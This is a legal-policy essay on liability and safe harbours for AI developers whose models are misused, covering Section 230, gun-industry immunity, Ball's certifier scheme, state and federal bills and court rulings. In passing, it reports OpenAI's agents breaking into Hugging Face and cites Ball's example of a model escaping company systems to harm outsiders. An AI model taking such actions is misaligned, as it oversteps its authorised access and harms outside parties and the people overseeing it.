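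*The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, is more cautious than the broad view its title suggests. A platform that delivers its users' content neutrally keeps its protection, just as the owner of a pipe is not responsible for the quality of water that somebody else sends through it. A platform whose AI tools transform that content or generate something new may lose that protection, and a chatbot generates most of its content itself. The firm therefore tells its clients to separate hosting from generating and to label AI output. In a follow-up the same month, it added that features which generate new content may lose First Amendment protection as well.

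Section 230 would help the developer most in Case B. The advertisements were unlawful because the investment fund did not exist, and the swindlers supplied that lie. A court could find that the model had only polished it. The argument is much weaker in Case A, where the model supplied the answers to the man's questions. The families might also complain that the developer did nothing about a conversation on its own servers, and it is not obvious that this complaint treats the developer as a publisher. Courts have only begun to rule on such questions.

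### A new immunity for AI

Some scholars who doubt that Section 230 applies to generative AI still think developers need protection. Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University suggests in *Generative AI Is Doomed* that the law could treat the model and its user as "some kind of co-creators", a status with no clear precedent. Jess Miers of the University of Akron told Reason that chatbots express their developers' editorial framing, which makes the developers at least partial creators and puts them outside Section 230. Miers still expects that AI will eventually need its own immunity, designed for this mixed authorship.

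A shield for developers could be broad or narrow. American Action Forum, a think tank, describes a broad option in which Congress would declare that developers are not liable for content that users direct their models to generate. That would protect the developer in both Case A and Case B, but the think tank worries that it would let harmful content spread. Miers makes a narrower argument, that liability is hard to justify when companies have "implemented reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately circumvents them".

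On that principle the developer in Case A would get no protection, because the man circumvented nothing when he asked his questions and the chatbot mostly answered. Case B is harder because the swindlers lied about their fund but did not have to get past any safeguard, so the developer would have to show that it was reasonable not to check. An immunity that depends on such questions is something like a safe harbour, and it no longer ends suits quickly.

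Broad immunity would end suits quickly, but mistakes in it could last a long time. Congress took 22 years to add the sex-trafficking exception to Section 230. A sensible drafter would put an expiry date on any immunity for AI developers, given how little anyone knows about what models will be able to do in five years.

### The gun makers' shield

The closest existing shield for a manufacturer is the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which Congress passed in 2005 after several American cities had sued gun makers over the costs of gun violence. It bars civil suits against makers and sellers of guns and ammunition for harm from "the criminal or unlawful misuse" of their products. The bar applies in any court and covers suits for damages, injunctions or fines. In 2025 the Supreme Court relied on the Act to stop Mexico's suit against Smith & Wesson and other companies.

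One exception to the Act allows suits for death, physical injury or property damage that results from a defect in a gun's design or manufacture. But if someone fired the gun in a deliberate criminal act, the law treats that act as the only proximate cause of the harm. The exception therefore covers a hunter whose rifle explodes but not the family of someone murdered with a gun.

A plaintiff can also sue a company that knowingly broke a state or federal statute on the sale or marketing of guns, if the violation was a proximate cause of the harm. Families of children murdered at Sandy Hook Elementary School used this exception against Remington, arguing that its advertising had violated Connecticut's unfair trade practices law. The state's supreme court let the claim proceed in 2019, and Remington's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. A further exception covers negligent entrustment,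 in which a seller supplies a gun to someone it knows, or should know, is likely to misuse it and cause injury.

If Congress copied the Act for AI, the families in Case A could no longer argue that the safeguards were badly designed, because the shooting was a crime. They might still argue negligent entrustment, because the developer kept supplying the chatbot to a man whose questions had become alarming, much as a shop might keep selling ammunition to a customer who kept mentioning a massacre. The cheated savers in Case B would be worse off. They suffered no physical injury or property damage, so they would have to prove that the developer knowingly broke a statute, and there may be no statute that fits.

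The wording would matter in Case C too. A federal bill on GovInfo would extend the bar on suits to harm from the "alteration, or modification" of a gun. Similar wording in an AI law would probably protect the publisher of an open-weight model if someone had removed the model's refusals.

Congress meant to protect companies whose guns work as designed, and the comparison with AI is weaker on this point. Guns are not designed to recognise murderers, but developers train their models to refuse to help them, so a chatbot that helps a murderer has failed at something its developer designed it to do. Federal law also requires gun dealers to hold licences and run background checks, and nothing comparable applies to selling access to a chatbot. Defenders of a shield can answer that guns are made to be dangerous and most uses of AI are harmless. That is true, but it does not explain why no one should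 be responsible when a safeguard fails.

### The White House clause

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (20 March 2026) asks Congress not to let states "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". In its section on protecting children, it also warns against "open-ended liability" that could lead to excessive litigation. The administration wants one national standard, "not fifty discordant ones". A practical reason for this is that a developer normally releases the same model nationwide, so the state with the harshest rules could in effect choose everyone's safeguards.

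How far the clause would protect developers depends on the meaning of "penalize". The word most naturally covers fines and prosecutions, such as those a state attorney general might bring, but the law firm Proskauer describes the clause as "something like a liability shield". If "penalize" includes awards of damages, the clause would remove most claims over misuse, because negligence and product liability are mainly state law and the framework offers no federal claim to replace them. Yet the same list would leave states free to enforce "laws of general applicability against AI developers and users", and negligence law is among the most generally applicable.

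Critics have reason to want clearer wording. A Senate Commerce Committee document on a 2025 proposal to stop states from regulating AI noted that the Supreme Court treats injury claims under state law as a form of "regulating". Just Security, an online law journal, argues that preserving general laws may leave victims with little recourse. In pending suits, developers say chatbots are services and therefore outside product liability law, and deny owing a duty of care to users who turn to chatbots for therapy.

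Tran is more concerned about the laws that states would stop writing. California requires operators of companion chatbots to have protocols for users in crisis. A company without a protocol breaks that law whatever its users do, so the law would probably survive. Monitoring is the safeguard most likely to have saved lives in Case A, but if a state required developers to keep monitoring users and adapt their safeguards, a developer could object that the state was penalising it for its users' conduct.

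Federal law has displaced injury claims before, but usually where a federal standard took their place. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court barred a claim that a car should have had a driver's airbag, because federal rules had deliberately given carmakers a choice of restraints. The White House clause would displace state penalties without any federal standard for preventing misuse.

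In Case A, the clause would stop a state from fining the developer for the shooting. The families could sue for negligence if "penalize" means only public penalties, but would probably lose that claim if the word also covers damages. The savers in Case B would be in the same position. Their state could still use its general fraud and consumer protection laws against a developer that had itself deceived people, for instance by advertising a nonexistent fraud check.

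Congress has not enacted the clause. Two days before the framework came out, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, her draft differs from the framework on developer liability and would repeal Section 230. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan published the draft with the $500 million threshold. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on the models' use. Ordinary negligence law does not regulate AI development specifically, so suits like those in Cases A and B would probably survive.

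Obernolte, Trahan and others then introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which the House referred to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) explains that the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers over catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. States would keep their general laws and could still regulate deployers and users, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor.

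The Senate draft with a duty of care would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Like the two House proposals, and unlike the White House clause, it gives developers relief from state rules in exchange for federal duties. Trahan has since drafted the CLAIM Act to make suing developers easier. Her party is set to control both chambers from January 2027 (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), so a shield without duties now looks unlikely to pass.

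## Proposals for protection in return for safeguards

Legal protection is easier to defend when developers have to earn it. Under a safe harbour, a developer is protected from misuse claims only while it meets a stated standard, such as passing an outside audit or acting on reports of crime. The public gets better safeguards, and the developer knows what it must do to avoid liability.

The effect of these proposals depends on their terms. The standard for safeguards may be written by a legislature, an auditor or the developer itself. The protection may cover all misuse or only certain harms, and it may be absolute or a presumption that a victim can rebut with evidence. Victims who can no longer sue the developer may have someone else to claim from, or nobody.

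### A standard known before the harm

Negligence law already protects a developer from liability if it took reasonable care, but the developer learns what counted as reasonable care only when a jury decides, after the harm has occurred. Under a safe harbour, the developer can read the standard it must meet before it releases the model.

Suppose the law only required drivers to go at a reasonable speed. A driver who crashed at 40 miles an hour would find out in court whether 40 was too fast. A safe harbour would work like a posted limit of 50 that excused everyone who stayed below it, even in fog. Under real traffic law, a driver below the limit can still be negligent. A safe harbour would give certainty but excuse some careless conduct, and how much it excused would depend on where lawmakers set the limit.

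AI developers would benefit more than most companies from legal certainty, because their industry is still working out what careful practice is. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, expects that courts which see AI as socially useful will not impose strict liability on its makers, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Plaintiffs would then have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

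A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care gives the developer limited extra protection. The court assumes the developer took care unless the victim proves otherwise, but in a negligence suit the victim already has to prove carelessness. In practice, the developer benefits because the jury hears of an official approval and a judge may be more willing to dismiss a weak case. The presumption would be useless against a strict liability claim, where taking care is no defence.

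### Ball's licensed certifiers

The most developed scheme is in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), which starts by criticizing negligence law. Ball argues that under negligence, judges and juries with no special expertise would write the first safety standards for AI, using whichever cases happened to reach them. Foreseeability would barely limit liability, because people can use intelligence for almost anything. Fraud victims cannot sue the telephone company, and Ball thinks AI will be just as basic a technology.

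He also argues that any liability rule would become strict liability in practice for open-weight models, because a developer can always put more safeguards on a closed model. That seems too pessimistic. Courts do not find every motorcycle defective merely because cars offer more protection, and they could likewise compare one open-weight release with another.

Ball concedes that any sound system must make developers bear the costs they impose on others "to at least some meaningful extent". He imagines criminals using AI agents to commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. If the law held only the criminals responsible, the police would have to pursue every case, while the developer would have little obligation to prevent further frauds. Ball calls it "fundamentally unjust" to leave all of this to the government and the taxpayer.

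His framework would work as follows:

1. A legislature sets up a commission, which licenses private certifiers that have technical competence and are independent of the industry.
2. Each certifier publishes standards for safety and security.
3. A developer decides whether to join and which certifier to use. The certifier audits it once a year.
4. While it holds a certificate, the developer is immune from tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
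5. The immunity does not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct, and the certifier can withdraw it from a developer that breaks the standards.
6. The commission audits the certifiers and can revoke their licences.

The immunity covers only tort claims, so consumer protection and civil rights statutes would still apply. It also excludes harm that the developer itself causes. Ball's example is a model that escapes from the company's internal systems and harms outsiders, which is close to what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face.

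Ball also suggests versions with weaker protection. The immunity could stop at, say, $500 million of property damage or a set number of deaths, above which the developer would have only a presumption of reasonable care, or no protection. Alternatively, the presumption could replace immunity at every level of harm, though Ball expects that some companies would then not bother to join.

A certified developer pays for the safeguards its certifier requires, but not for harm that occurs despite them. A careful developer is in the same position under negligence law. The difference is that certification also protects a developer that is careless, though not grossly so, from liability that negligence law would impose.

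Suppose that in Case A the certifier required monitoring, the software flagged the gunman's conversation, and a tired employee closed the alert without reading it. Under negligence law, the families would have a good argument. Under Ball's framework, they would get nothing from the developer unless a court called the mistake gross negligence. If managers had read the conversation and done nothing, the exception for recklessness would probably let the families sue.

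In Case B the savers could still sue the deployer, unless it had its own certificate. Case C is harder because, as Ball admits, publishers of open-weight models cannot guarantee several of the usual safeguards. He calls the answer "unclear" and suggests that open models might have separate standards. A publisher that met them would owe the dead patient's family nothing, even though nobody could withdraw the model once it was released.

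Because joining is voluntary, the appeal of immunity depends on how much liability it removes. If courts dismissed most misuse suits, developers would gain little from paying auditors. By October 2026 the pressure was towards greater liability, Kahn (2026) reported in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*. A real prospect of strict liability would make a certificate far more attractive. The Institute for Law & AI has suggested that developers whose model parameters are stolen should face strict liability but be able to apply for a safe harbour. It also noted a perverse incentive, since a developer could avoid liability for theft by publishing the parameters itself.

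### Three bills

Legislators have tried versions of this exchange in three bills. California's SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, was originally close to Ball's plan. According to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*, the bill's sponsor was Fathom. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his paper. In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act (U.S. Congress, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, 2025). In February 2026, Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed SB 3444 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*).

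| Scheme | Who sets the standard | Harms covered | Strength of protection | What victims keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's framework | Private certifiers with a government licence | Misuse by others | Immunity, except for reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct | Claims against the wrongdoer; claims under statutes |
| SB 813, as signed | Auditors may use standards identified under the law | Any harm | None; a court may weigh the audit as evidence | Every existing claim |
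| RISE Act | Congress, through disclosure rules | Errors in a licensed professional's work for a client | Immunity, except for recklessness or wilful misconduct | A claim against the professional |
| SB 3444 | Mainly the developer, in its own safety protocol | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, from certain weapons or autonomous crimes | Immunity, unless the developer caused the harm recklessly or on purpose | Claims against any human wrongdoer |

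California's SB 813 lost its safe harbour in stages. The March 2025 version would have given civil immunity for harm from a model that a private body had certified (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). The May version offered only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains no protection (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Under that law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" in a suit over harm from an AI system.

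California has therefore kept the auditors but dropped the legal protection for developers who hire them. Hiring an auditor is voluntary, and the state has until 1 January 2028 to set the rules for designating them. A developer might still want an audit to show a jury, but one that found weak monitoring would help the families in Case A.

The RISE Act often comes up in this debate, though it has little to do with misuse. It covers cases where a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, relies in good faith on a model's false answer. To be immune from liability, the developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the model's training data, testing and limits, and a model specification, which sets out the instructions that shape its behaviour. It would also have to tell professionals plainly where the product fails. If it took more than 30 days to update these documents after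 releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure, it would lose its immunity for harm caused by the delay.

That exchange is sensible between a developer and a doctor. The doctor can use a published list of failures to avoid mistakes, and the patient can still sue the doctor, who probably has insurance. Neither point applies to Cases A, B and C, because gunmen and swindlers do not need a warning about the model's limits, and victims who cannot sue the developer can sue only the criminal. The bill has no cosponsors, and AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action on it since its introduction.

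SB 3444 addressed misuse only in the worst disasters. If terrorists used a model to make a nerve agent and killed 90 people, the families could sue the developer, but if they killed 110, the developer would be immune as long as it had met the conditions. The families would then lose even the part of the damages that the company could have paid, though defenders could say that a loss of that size might bankrupt it anyway. Ball's softer version, in which protection shrinks as the harm grows, makes more sense.

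The conditions were also light. A developer had to publish a transparency report and a safety protocol covering matters including testing, risk thresholds and monitoring, but the bill set no minimum standard for the protocol's contents. The developer also had to have followed the protocol "prior to the release" of the model. On that wording, a developer that neglected its monitoring after release could have kept its immunity. A developer could also qualify by accepting the safety requirements under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models, if it already had a similar protocol.

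OpenAI supported the Illinois bill SB 3444, according to PPC Land, while Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reported that Anthropic opposed it. The state Senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times, then sent it back to the Assignments committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315, which requires independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this requirement the law's most notable addition to the California and New York model. The state enforces the law, and victims cannot sue under it, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

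### Altman's suggestion

In 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, relays this from Politico and likens it to the demand of European Socialists and Greens that AI companies answer for harm as other manufacturers do. The idea is to impose liability, with no mention of protection, though people could mistake it for another safe harbour.

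It adds a trigger that would bring a company under the framework because of what its model can do, whatever the model cost to train. The Hugging Face attack was a malfunction, but a model that can break into a hospital unprompted can also do it for criminals, so the same trigger could cover Case C. It remains open what standard such a company would have to meet, which losses it would pay for and whether good safeguards would be a defence.

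If lawmakers made such safeguards a defence, they would create a safe harbour for the most dangerous models. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to impose a general duty on developers, hosting services, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. The duty would need much more detail before a court could apply it.

### Notice of a private conversation

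A notice rule, which requires no certifier, protects a company unless it learns of specific misuse and fails to act. The EU exempts hosts from liability on these terms. In the United States, the Take It Down Act gives certain platforms 48 hours after a valid report to remove intimate images published without consent, according to Axios.

Such rules suit public material because the victim can see the image and report it. The platform then removes it, and much of the harm stops. In Case A, only the man and the developer could see the conversation, so the people he was going to shoot could not have reported it.

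Notice could come from someone who knew the user, such as a sister who had heard him talk about the shopping centre. But she could only name him, not point to a message, so the developer would have to search his conversations to find out whether she was right. A vindictive former husband could trigger the same kind of search. A workable law would have to set how much detail a report needs before a company may, or must, open someone's private chats.

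More often the only warning would come from the developer's own monitoring. If the company is held to "know" whatever its software flags, the *Zeran* court's worry that liability would discourage services from looking for bad material applies here too, and the developer may flag less or delete conversations sooner. If only a human reader's knowledge counts, the company has a reason to keep people from reading the alerts.

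Lawmakers could avoid this problem by making monitoring a condition of protection. A developer would have to run a monitoring system of a set quality and have an employee read serious alerts within, say, two days. If it did, it would be liable only for misuse that the employee found and the company ignored. This combines notice with a standard like Ball's, and it looks better than either alone for chatbots that developers run themselves.

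The law would still have to define what a developer must do once it has notice of misuse. Closing the account may be enough to stop a swindler, but it does not stop a gunman, who already has his answers and can open an account with a competitor. Where lives are at risk, an effective notice rule would become a duty to warn the police, which is roughly what the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs say OpenAI owed them.

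Notice works best in Case B, where a bank or a cheated saver could report the advertisements and the deployer could trace them to an account and close it. People who had already lost their savings would get nothing from either company, and the law would have to specify whether telling the deployer counts as telling the developer. In Case C notice achieves nothing, because the publisher of an open-weight model cannot withdraw the copies after learning of the attack.

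### Lax certifiers, old standards and unpaid victims

Critics of certification expect developers to seek out the laxest certifier. The worry is reasonable, because before the 2008 financial crisis banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that failed. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, though favorable to the early bill, urged caution about who would decide whether a company was making a good-faith effort.

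Ball replies that if a certifier ignores bad practice and a major harm follows, the commission can revoke the certifier's licence, and every developer it certified loses protection at once. A careful company would therefore avoid a certifier known to be lenient, because a competitor's carelessness could end the company's own immunity.

The commission's power to revoke a certifier's licence would work well against a small rogue certifier. It might hesitate to use that power against one that had certified most of the industry, since all those companies would be exposed to lawsuits at once. Ball himself calls the power a blunt instrument. He does not say whether companies would also lose protection for the harm that prompted the revocation. If they didn't, the victims of the disaster that exposed the certifier would still be unable to sue.

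Rules on how auditors are paid help a little to keep them independent. California lets its designated auditors charge the companies they assess at market rates but bars payments that depend on the result. This stops companies from paying extra for a favorable result, but auditors still want to be hired again the next year.

Standards also go out of date. By Ball's own account, developers change their models almost weekly, so a certificate from an annual audit may soon describe a model that no longer exists. He would answer that his certifiers audit the company and its practices, and that private bodies can revise their rules faster than a government agency can. Both points are fair, but delay matters more under a safe harbour than under negligence law. A jury in a negligence case can ask whether the developer should have adopted a new filter that everyone in the industry knew about, whereas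 a developer with a valid certificate can reply that its certifier had not yet required it.

The objection about victims is the hardest to answer. Supporters of a safe harbour can say that better safeguards will mean fewer victims, and that about half the money in lawsuits goes to costs. Ball notes that an estimated 85% of the money reaches victims under the federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Program.

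The vaccine comparison supports the critics' case more than Ball's. When Congress restricted suits against vaccine makers in 1986, it also set up a fund for injured people, paid for by a small tax on each dose. Ball's framework, the RISE Act and SB 3444 all restrict suits without setting up a fund. A levy on certified developers could pay for one, and they could cover the levy with what they saved on lawsuits.

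## Is a model's output the developer's own content?

How much a developer would concede in return for a safe harbour depends on how much legal protection it already has. In the United States, a developer sued over misuse can first invoke Section 230 as a defence. That defence fails if the developer itself provided the model's output.

A hosted chatbot usually meets the first two of the statute's three conditions. It is an online service, and a victim who sues over its advice is treating the developer as the speaker of that advice. A model that people download may fail even the first condition, because the statute defines an online service as one that gives several users access to a server. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) point out in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that a model running on someone's own machine may not fit that definition. The publisher of the open-weight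 model in Case C would therefore start at a disadvantage, though Henderson and his coauthors think a trivial change, such as having the model check the time over the internet, would remove it.

Most of the argument is about the third condition, that the information came from someone else.

### The material contribution test

A service loses protection if it had any part in the "development" of the unlawful content. A broad reading of that word would cover a website that corrected a typing error, and hardly any service would be protected. The Ninth Circuit adopted a narrower reading in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). Roommates.com matched people looking for shared housing. It made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and it used the answers to decide which listings each person saw. Two housing groups argued that this was illegal discrimination.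 The site also had an open comments box, where some users wrote discriminatory comments unprompted.

The court held that a site helps to develop unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". Roommates.com did so through its compulsory questions and filtering, so it lost protection for both. It kept protection for the comments box because it asked for nothing in particular there and passed on whatever users wrote.

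The judges added that a site would keep its protection if it corrected the spelling in a libellous message, because the correction would not make the message any more libellous. But it would lose that protection if it deleted the "not" from "he did not steal the artwork", because the deletion would create the libel. The test depends on who supplied the part that breaks the law, and hardly at all on who wrote most of the words.

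Roommates.com eventually won in 2012, when the same court held that federal housing law did not cover people's choice of whom to live with. Losing a Section 230 defence only means that the suit continues, and several of the AI cases have gone the same way.

### Quotations and summaries

Henderson and colleagues apply the test to AI by looking at how a system produces its text. The safest design only finds passages on other people's websites and copies them word for word, as Google has long done in the extracts under its search results. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), Google's extract from a list of court cases ran a man's name together with a charge of indecency with a child, which belonged to the entry before his. The Sixth Circuit still ruled for Google because the words all came from another site.

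A quotation can even reverse its source's meaning. Henderson and colleagues describe a search about what to do when someone has a seizure, which Google answered with a medical site's list of things *not* to do. The site had written every word, but Google left out the heading, which reversed the meaning much as deleting the word "not" would. They think courts would be less willing to protect such an answer.

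Summaries are harder to classify. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches for relevant pages and adds them to the model's input, and the model writes an answer based on them. The answer may be faithful to the pages or contain claims that appear in none of them.

Two German courts disagreed about such summaries in 2026. They had to decide much the same question that Section 230 raises, though they were not applying that law. When someone typed the name of a Munich publisher into Google, it suggested adding the German word for "scam". Users who accepted the suggestion saw an AI Overview, the summary Google places above its results. It began with "Yes" and described subscription traps, frequent changes of name and steps for victims to take. None of the linked pages had connected the publisher with the dubious firms whose conduct the Overview described. In LG München I (2026),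 the Munich regional court held that the Overview's claims were Google's own statements and ordered it to stop making them.

The court also reasoned that Google could have compared the summary with the pages it drew on, which is far easier than checking the whole web. It added that the publisher had nobody else to sue, since the owners of those pages had never accused the publisher of anything. Google argued that readers could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that the chance for readers to check a false statement does not excuse whoever made it. They also denied Google the European exemption for hosts.

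*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of direct liability unusual. Google planned to appeal, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). The order was only an interim injunction, which requires no fault under German law, so it does not establish that Google would owe damages.

Days later, a Berlin court took the opposite view in a perfume company's trademark suit, The Decoder reported. Google's AI answers had listed brand names for people looking for cheaper imitations. The judges called the answers a "new search result format" and thought an ordinary user would realise that Google was only collecting what other sites said.

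The results may differ because the Berlin answers repeated information that was already online, while the Munich answers contained an accusation that nobody else had made. Both results make sense if a faithful summary counts as its sources' content and an invented claim counts as the company's own, though some of the judges' reasoning does not fit that distinction. The material contribution test would probably lead to the same distinction.

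### Bouck, Suddeth and the advertisements in Case B

Case B has a close real-life counterpart. Swindlers advertised investment groups on Facebook and Instagram, and in those groups they talked up the shares of a small Chinese company so that they could sell their own shares at a profit. Some advertisements appeared to show Kevin O'Leary of the television programme *Shark Tank*, or Savita Subramanian, a Bank of America strategist. People who lost money sued Meta in *Bouck v. Meta*. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that swindlers had used their likenesses in advertisements for a similar fraud. On 24 March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court in northern California ruled that Section 230 protected Meta in *Suddeth* but not in *Bouck*.

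The difference lay in what the plaintiffs said Meta had done. In *Suddeth*, they alleged that its algorithms had spread the advertisements. Seeborg held that this was only "facilitation", because Meta's tools were neutral and only the scammers had chosen to lie. In *Bouck*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's tools had helped to write the advertisements. The most important of these tools, Advantage+ Creative, uses generative AI to alter an advertiser's images and produce new versions of its text.

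A Reuters journalist had tested the tool by asking for an advertisement about "making 10% weekly returns". One result promised "steady weekly income with our proven system". Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, points out that the journalist had written nothing like this. Seeborg accepted that the tool needed the swindlers' inspiration, but held that the language it produced "is still the creation of Meta".

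The two rulings are unusually easy to compare because they came from the same judge on the same day and involved the same company and kind of fraud. But Seeborg was ruling on motions to dismiss, so he had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. Nobody has established that AI wrote any sentence the *Bouck* victims read. Future plaintiffs can also learn from the rulings and mention the AI tools in their complaints. That approach had already worked in 2024, when Judge Casey Pitts let a similar claim proceed in *Forrest v. Meta*. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* compares that case with the 2026 rulings.

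The reach of the reasoning in *Bouck* is less clear. Meta's tool plausibly contributed to the illegality by supplying the "proven system" claim, which was new and false. But Seeborg also relied on *Forrest*, where the judge had thought it enough that Meta's tools made an advertisement more engaging. That is hard to reconcile with the spelling example in *Roommates.com*. Livelier wording makes a fraud more successful without making it more false. If livelier wording were enough to remove protection, almost any writing assistant would lose it.

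In Case B, the developer's defence depends largely on what the model added. Suppose the swindlers typed "write an ad for my fund, which returns 12 per cent a year". If the model only improved the sentence, the swindlers supplied the whole lie, and the developer has a respectable Section 230 defence. If the model added that the fund was "audited every year" and "trusted by 4,000 families", it supplied part of the lie. The narrower reading therefore gives developers a good reason to stop their models from inventing facts about a product. Honest users would lose very little, because invented claims are useful to a swindler but an honest fund manager would delete them.

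Meta built the tool, offered it to advertisers and carried the advertisements, whereas in Case B a different company fills each role. The social network could rely on *Suddeth*, and the developer would have to answer *Bouck*. Henderson and colleagues think a service offering another company's model probably keeps its protection even if the model's creator does not, because the text comes from somebody else's model. If they are right, the deployer would have a stronger defence than the developer, even though the deployer was best placed to check whether the fund existed. It could still lose that defence if it had instructed the model to promise high returns.

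Seeborg nevertheless dismissed the *Bouck* victims' case on 11 June. He agreed with Meta that if it had helped to write false statements that led people to buy shares, the suit was really about securities fraud, and a 1998 federal statute bars large class actions of that kind under state law. If the statements had not influenced the purchases, Meta argued, they had not caused the losses. Goldman (2026) reports in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that a second judge dismissed two similar suits in July. He doubts that the *Bouck* plaintiffs will try a federal securities claim instead, because such claims are hard to plead.

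The savers in Case B could probably avoid this problem, because the 1998 statute mainly concerns nationally traded securities and their fund did not exist. In *Chadbourne & Parke v. Troice* (2014), the Supreme Court let victims of a Ponzi scheme sue under state law because they had not bought nationally traded securities.

### Chatbots that write something new

A developer has the weakest claim to protection when its chatbot answers a question from scratch. The fact that other people wrote the training data is a weak argument for protection, since human authors also learn from other people's writing. The developer's claim is stronger when the user pastes in a text and asks the chatbot to repeat or imitate it, but the man in Case A supplied only questions.

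During the February 2023 Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations of terrorist videos, Justice Neil Gorsuch seemed to regard newly written text as unprotected by Section 230. He said that AI "generates poetry, it generates polemics today" and that such content "is not protected". But he was setting up a question to a lawyer, and immediately added "let's assume that's right". The Court decided the case without ruling on Section 230, so his remark is not binding and shows only one justice's inclination.

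The Third Circuit's decision in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) carries more weight. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after TikTok's algorithm showed her a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they faint. Another user had made the video, so on the older view Section 230 protected TikTok. But in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court had recently reasoned that a platform's selection of other people's posts can be its own expression, which the First Amendment protects. The Third Circuit concluded that if TikTok's recommendations were its own expression, they were not somebody else's information.

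Seeborg's ruling in *Suddeth* supports the opposite conclusion, and Techdirt has called the *Anderson* decision "pure poppycock". Critics reasonably object that a newspaper expresses itself when it chooses which readers' letters to print, and that Congress wrote Section 230 to protect online services that make similar choices. But developers would gain little if *Anderson* were wrong, because a court could protect the selection of other people's videos and still hold that composing an answer is different. If *Anderson* is right, their position is worse, because a developer that defends its chatbot's answers as its own free speech will find it awkward to argue that somebody else provided them.

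In *Walters v. OpenAI*, an early American defamation suit over a chatbot's answer, OpenAI did not plead Section 230. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on ordinary defamation grounds. The judge found that a reader who had seen OpenAI's warnings about errors would not have taken the answer as fact, and that Walters had not shown fault or damage. OpenAI's decision not to plead Section 230 suggests that it doubted the defence, though a company with several good arguments may leave one out to avoid a bad precedent.

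A later suit has gone better for the plaintiff so far. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google over false statements he says its AI tools made about him, and on 24 July 2026 Google failed to end the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Debate about the case has moved on to fault. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses Starbuck's "sensational" theory for proving actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. No American appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's own answers.

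### Which designs the law rewards

Henderson and colleagues worry that the test penalises developers for making their models safer. A system might keep its protection if it copies a web page encouraging suicide word for word, but lose it if it has been trained to write a kinder answer. Developers also train their models on ideal answers that they pay people to write. This makes the output look more like the company's own speech, whereas ratings from ordinary users might count as other people's information. A developer that wanted protection would then rely less on its own experts and more on its users, some of whom will try to corrupt the model. Copyright law, by contrast, discourages close copying, which weakens a fair use defence.

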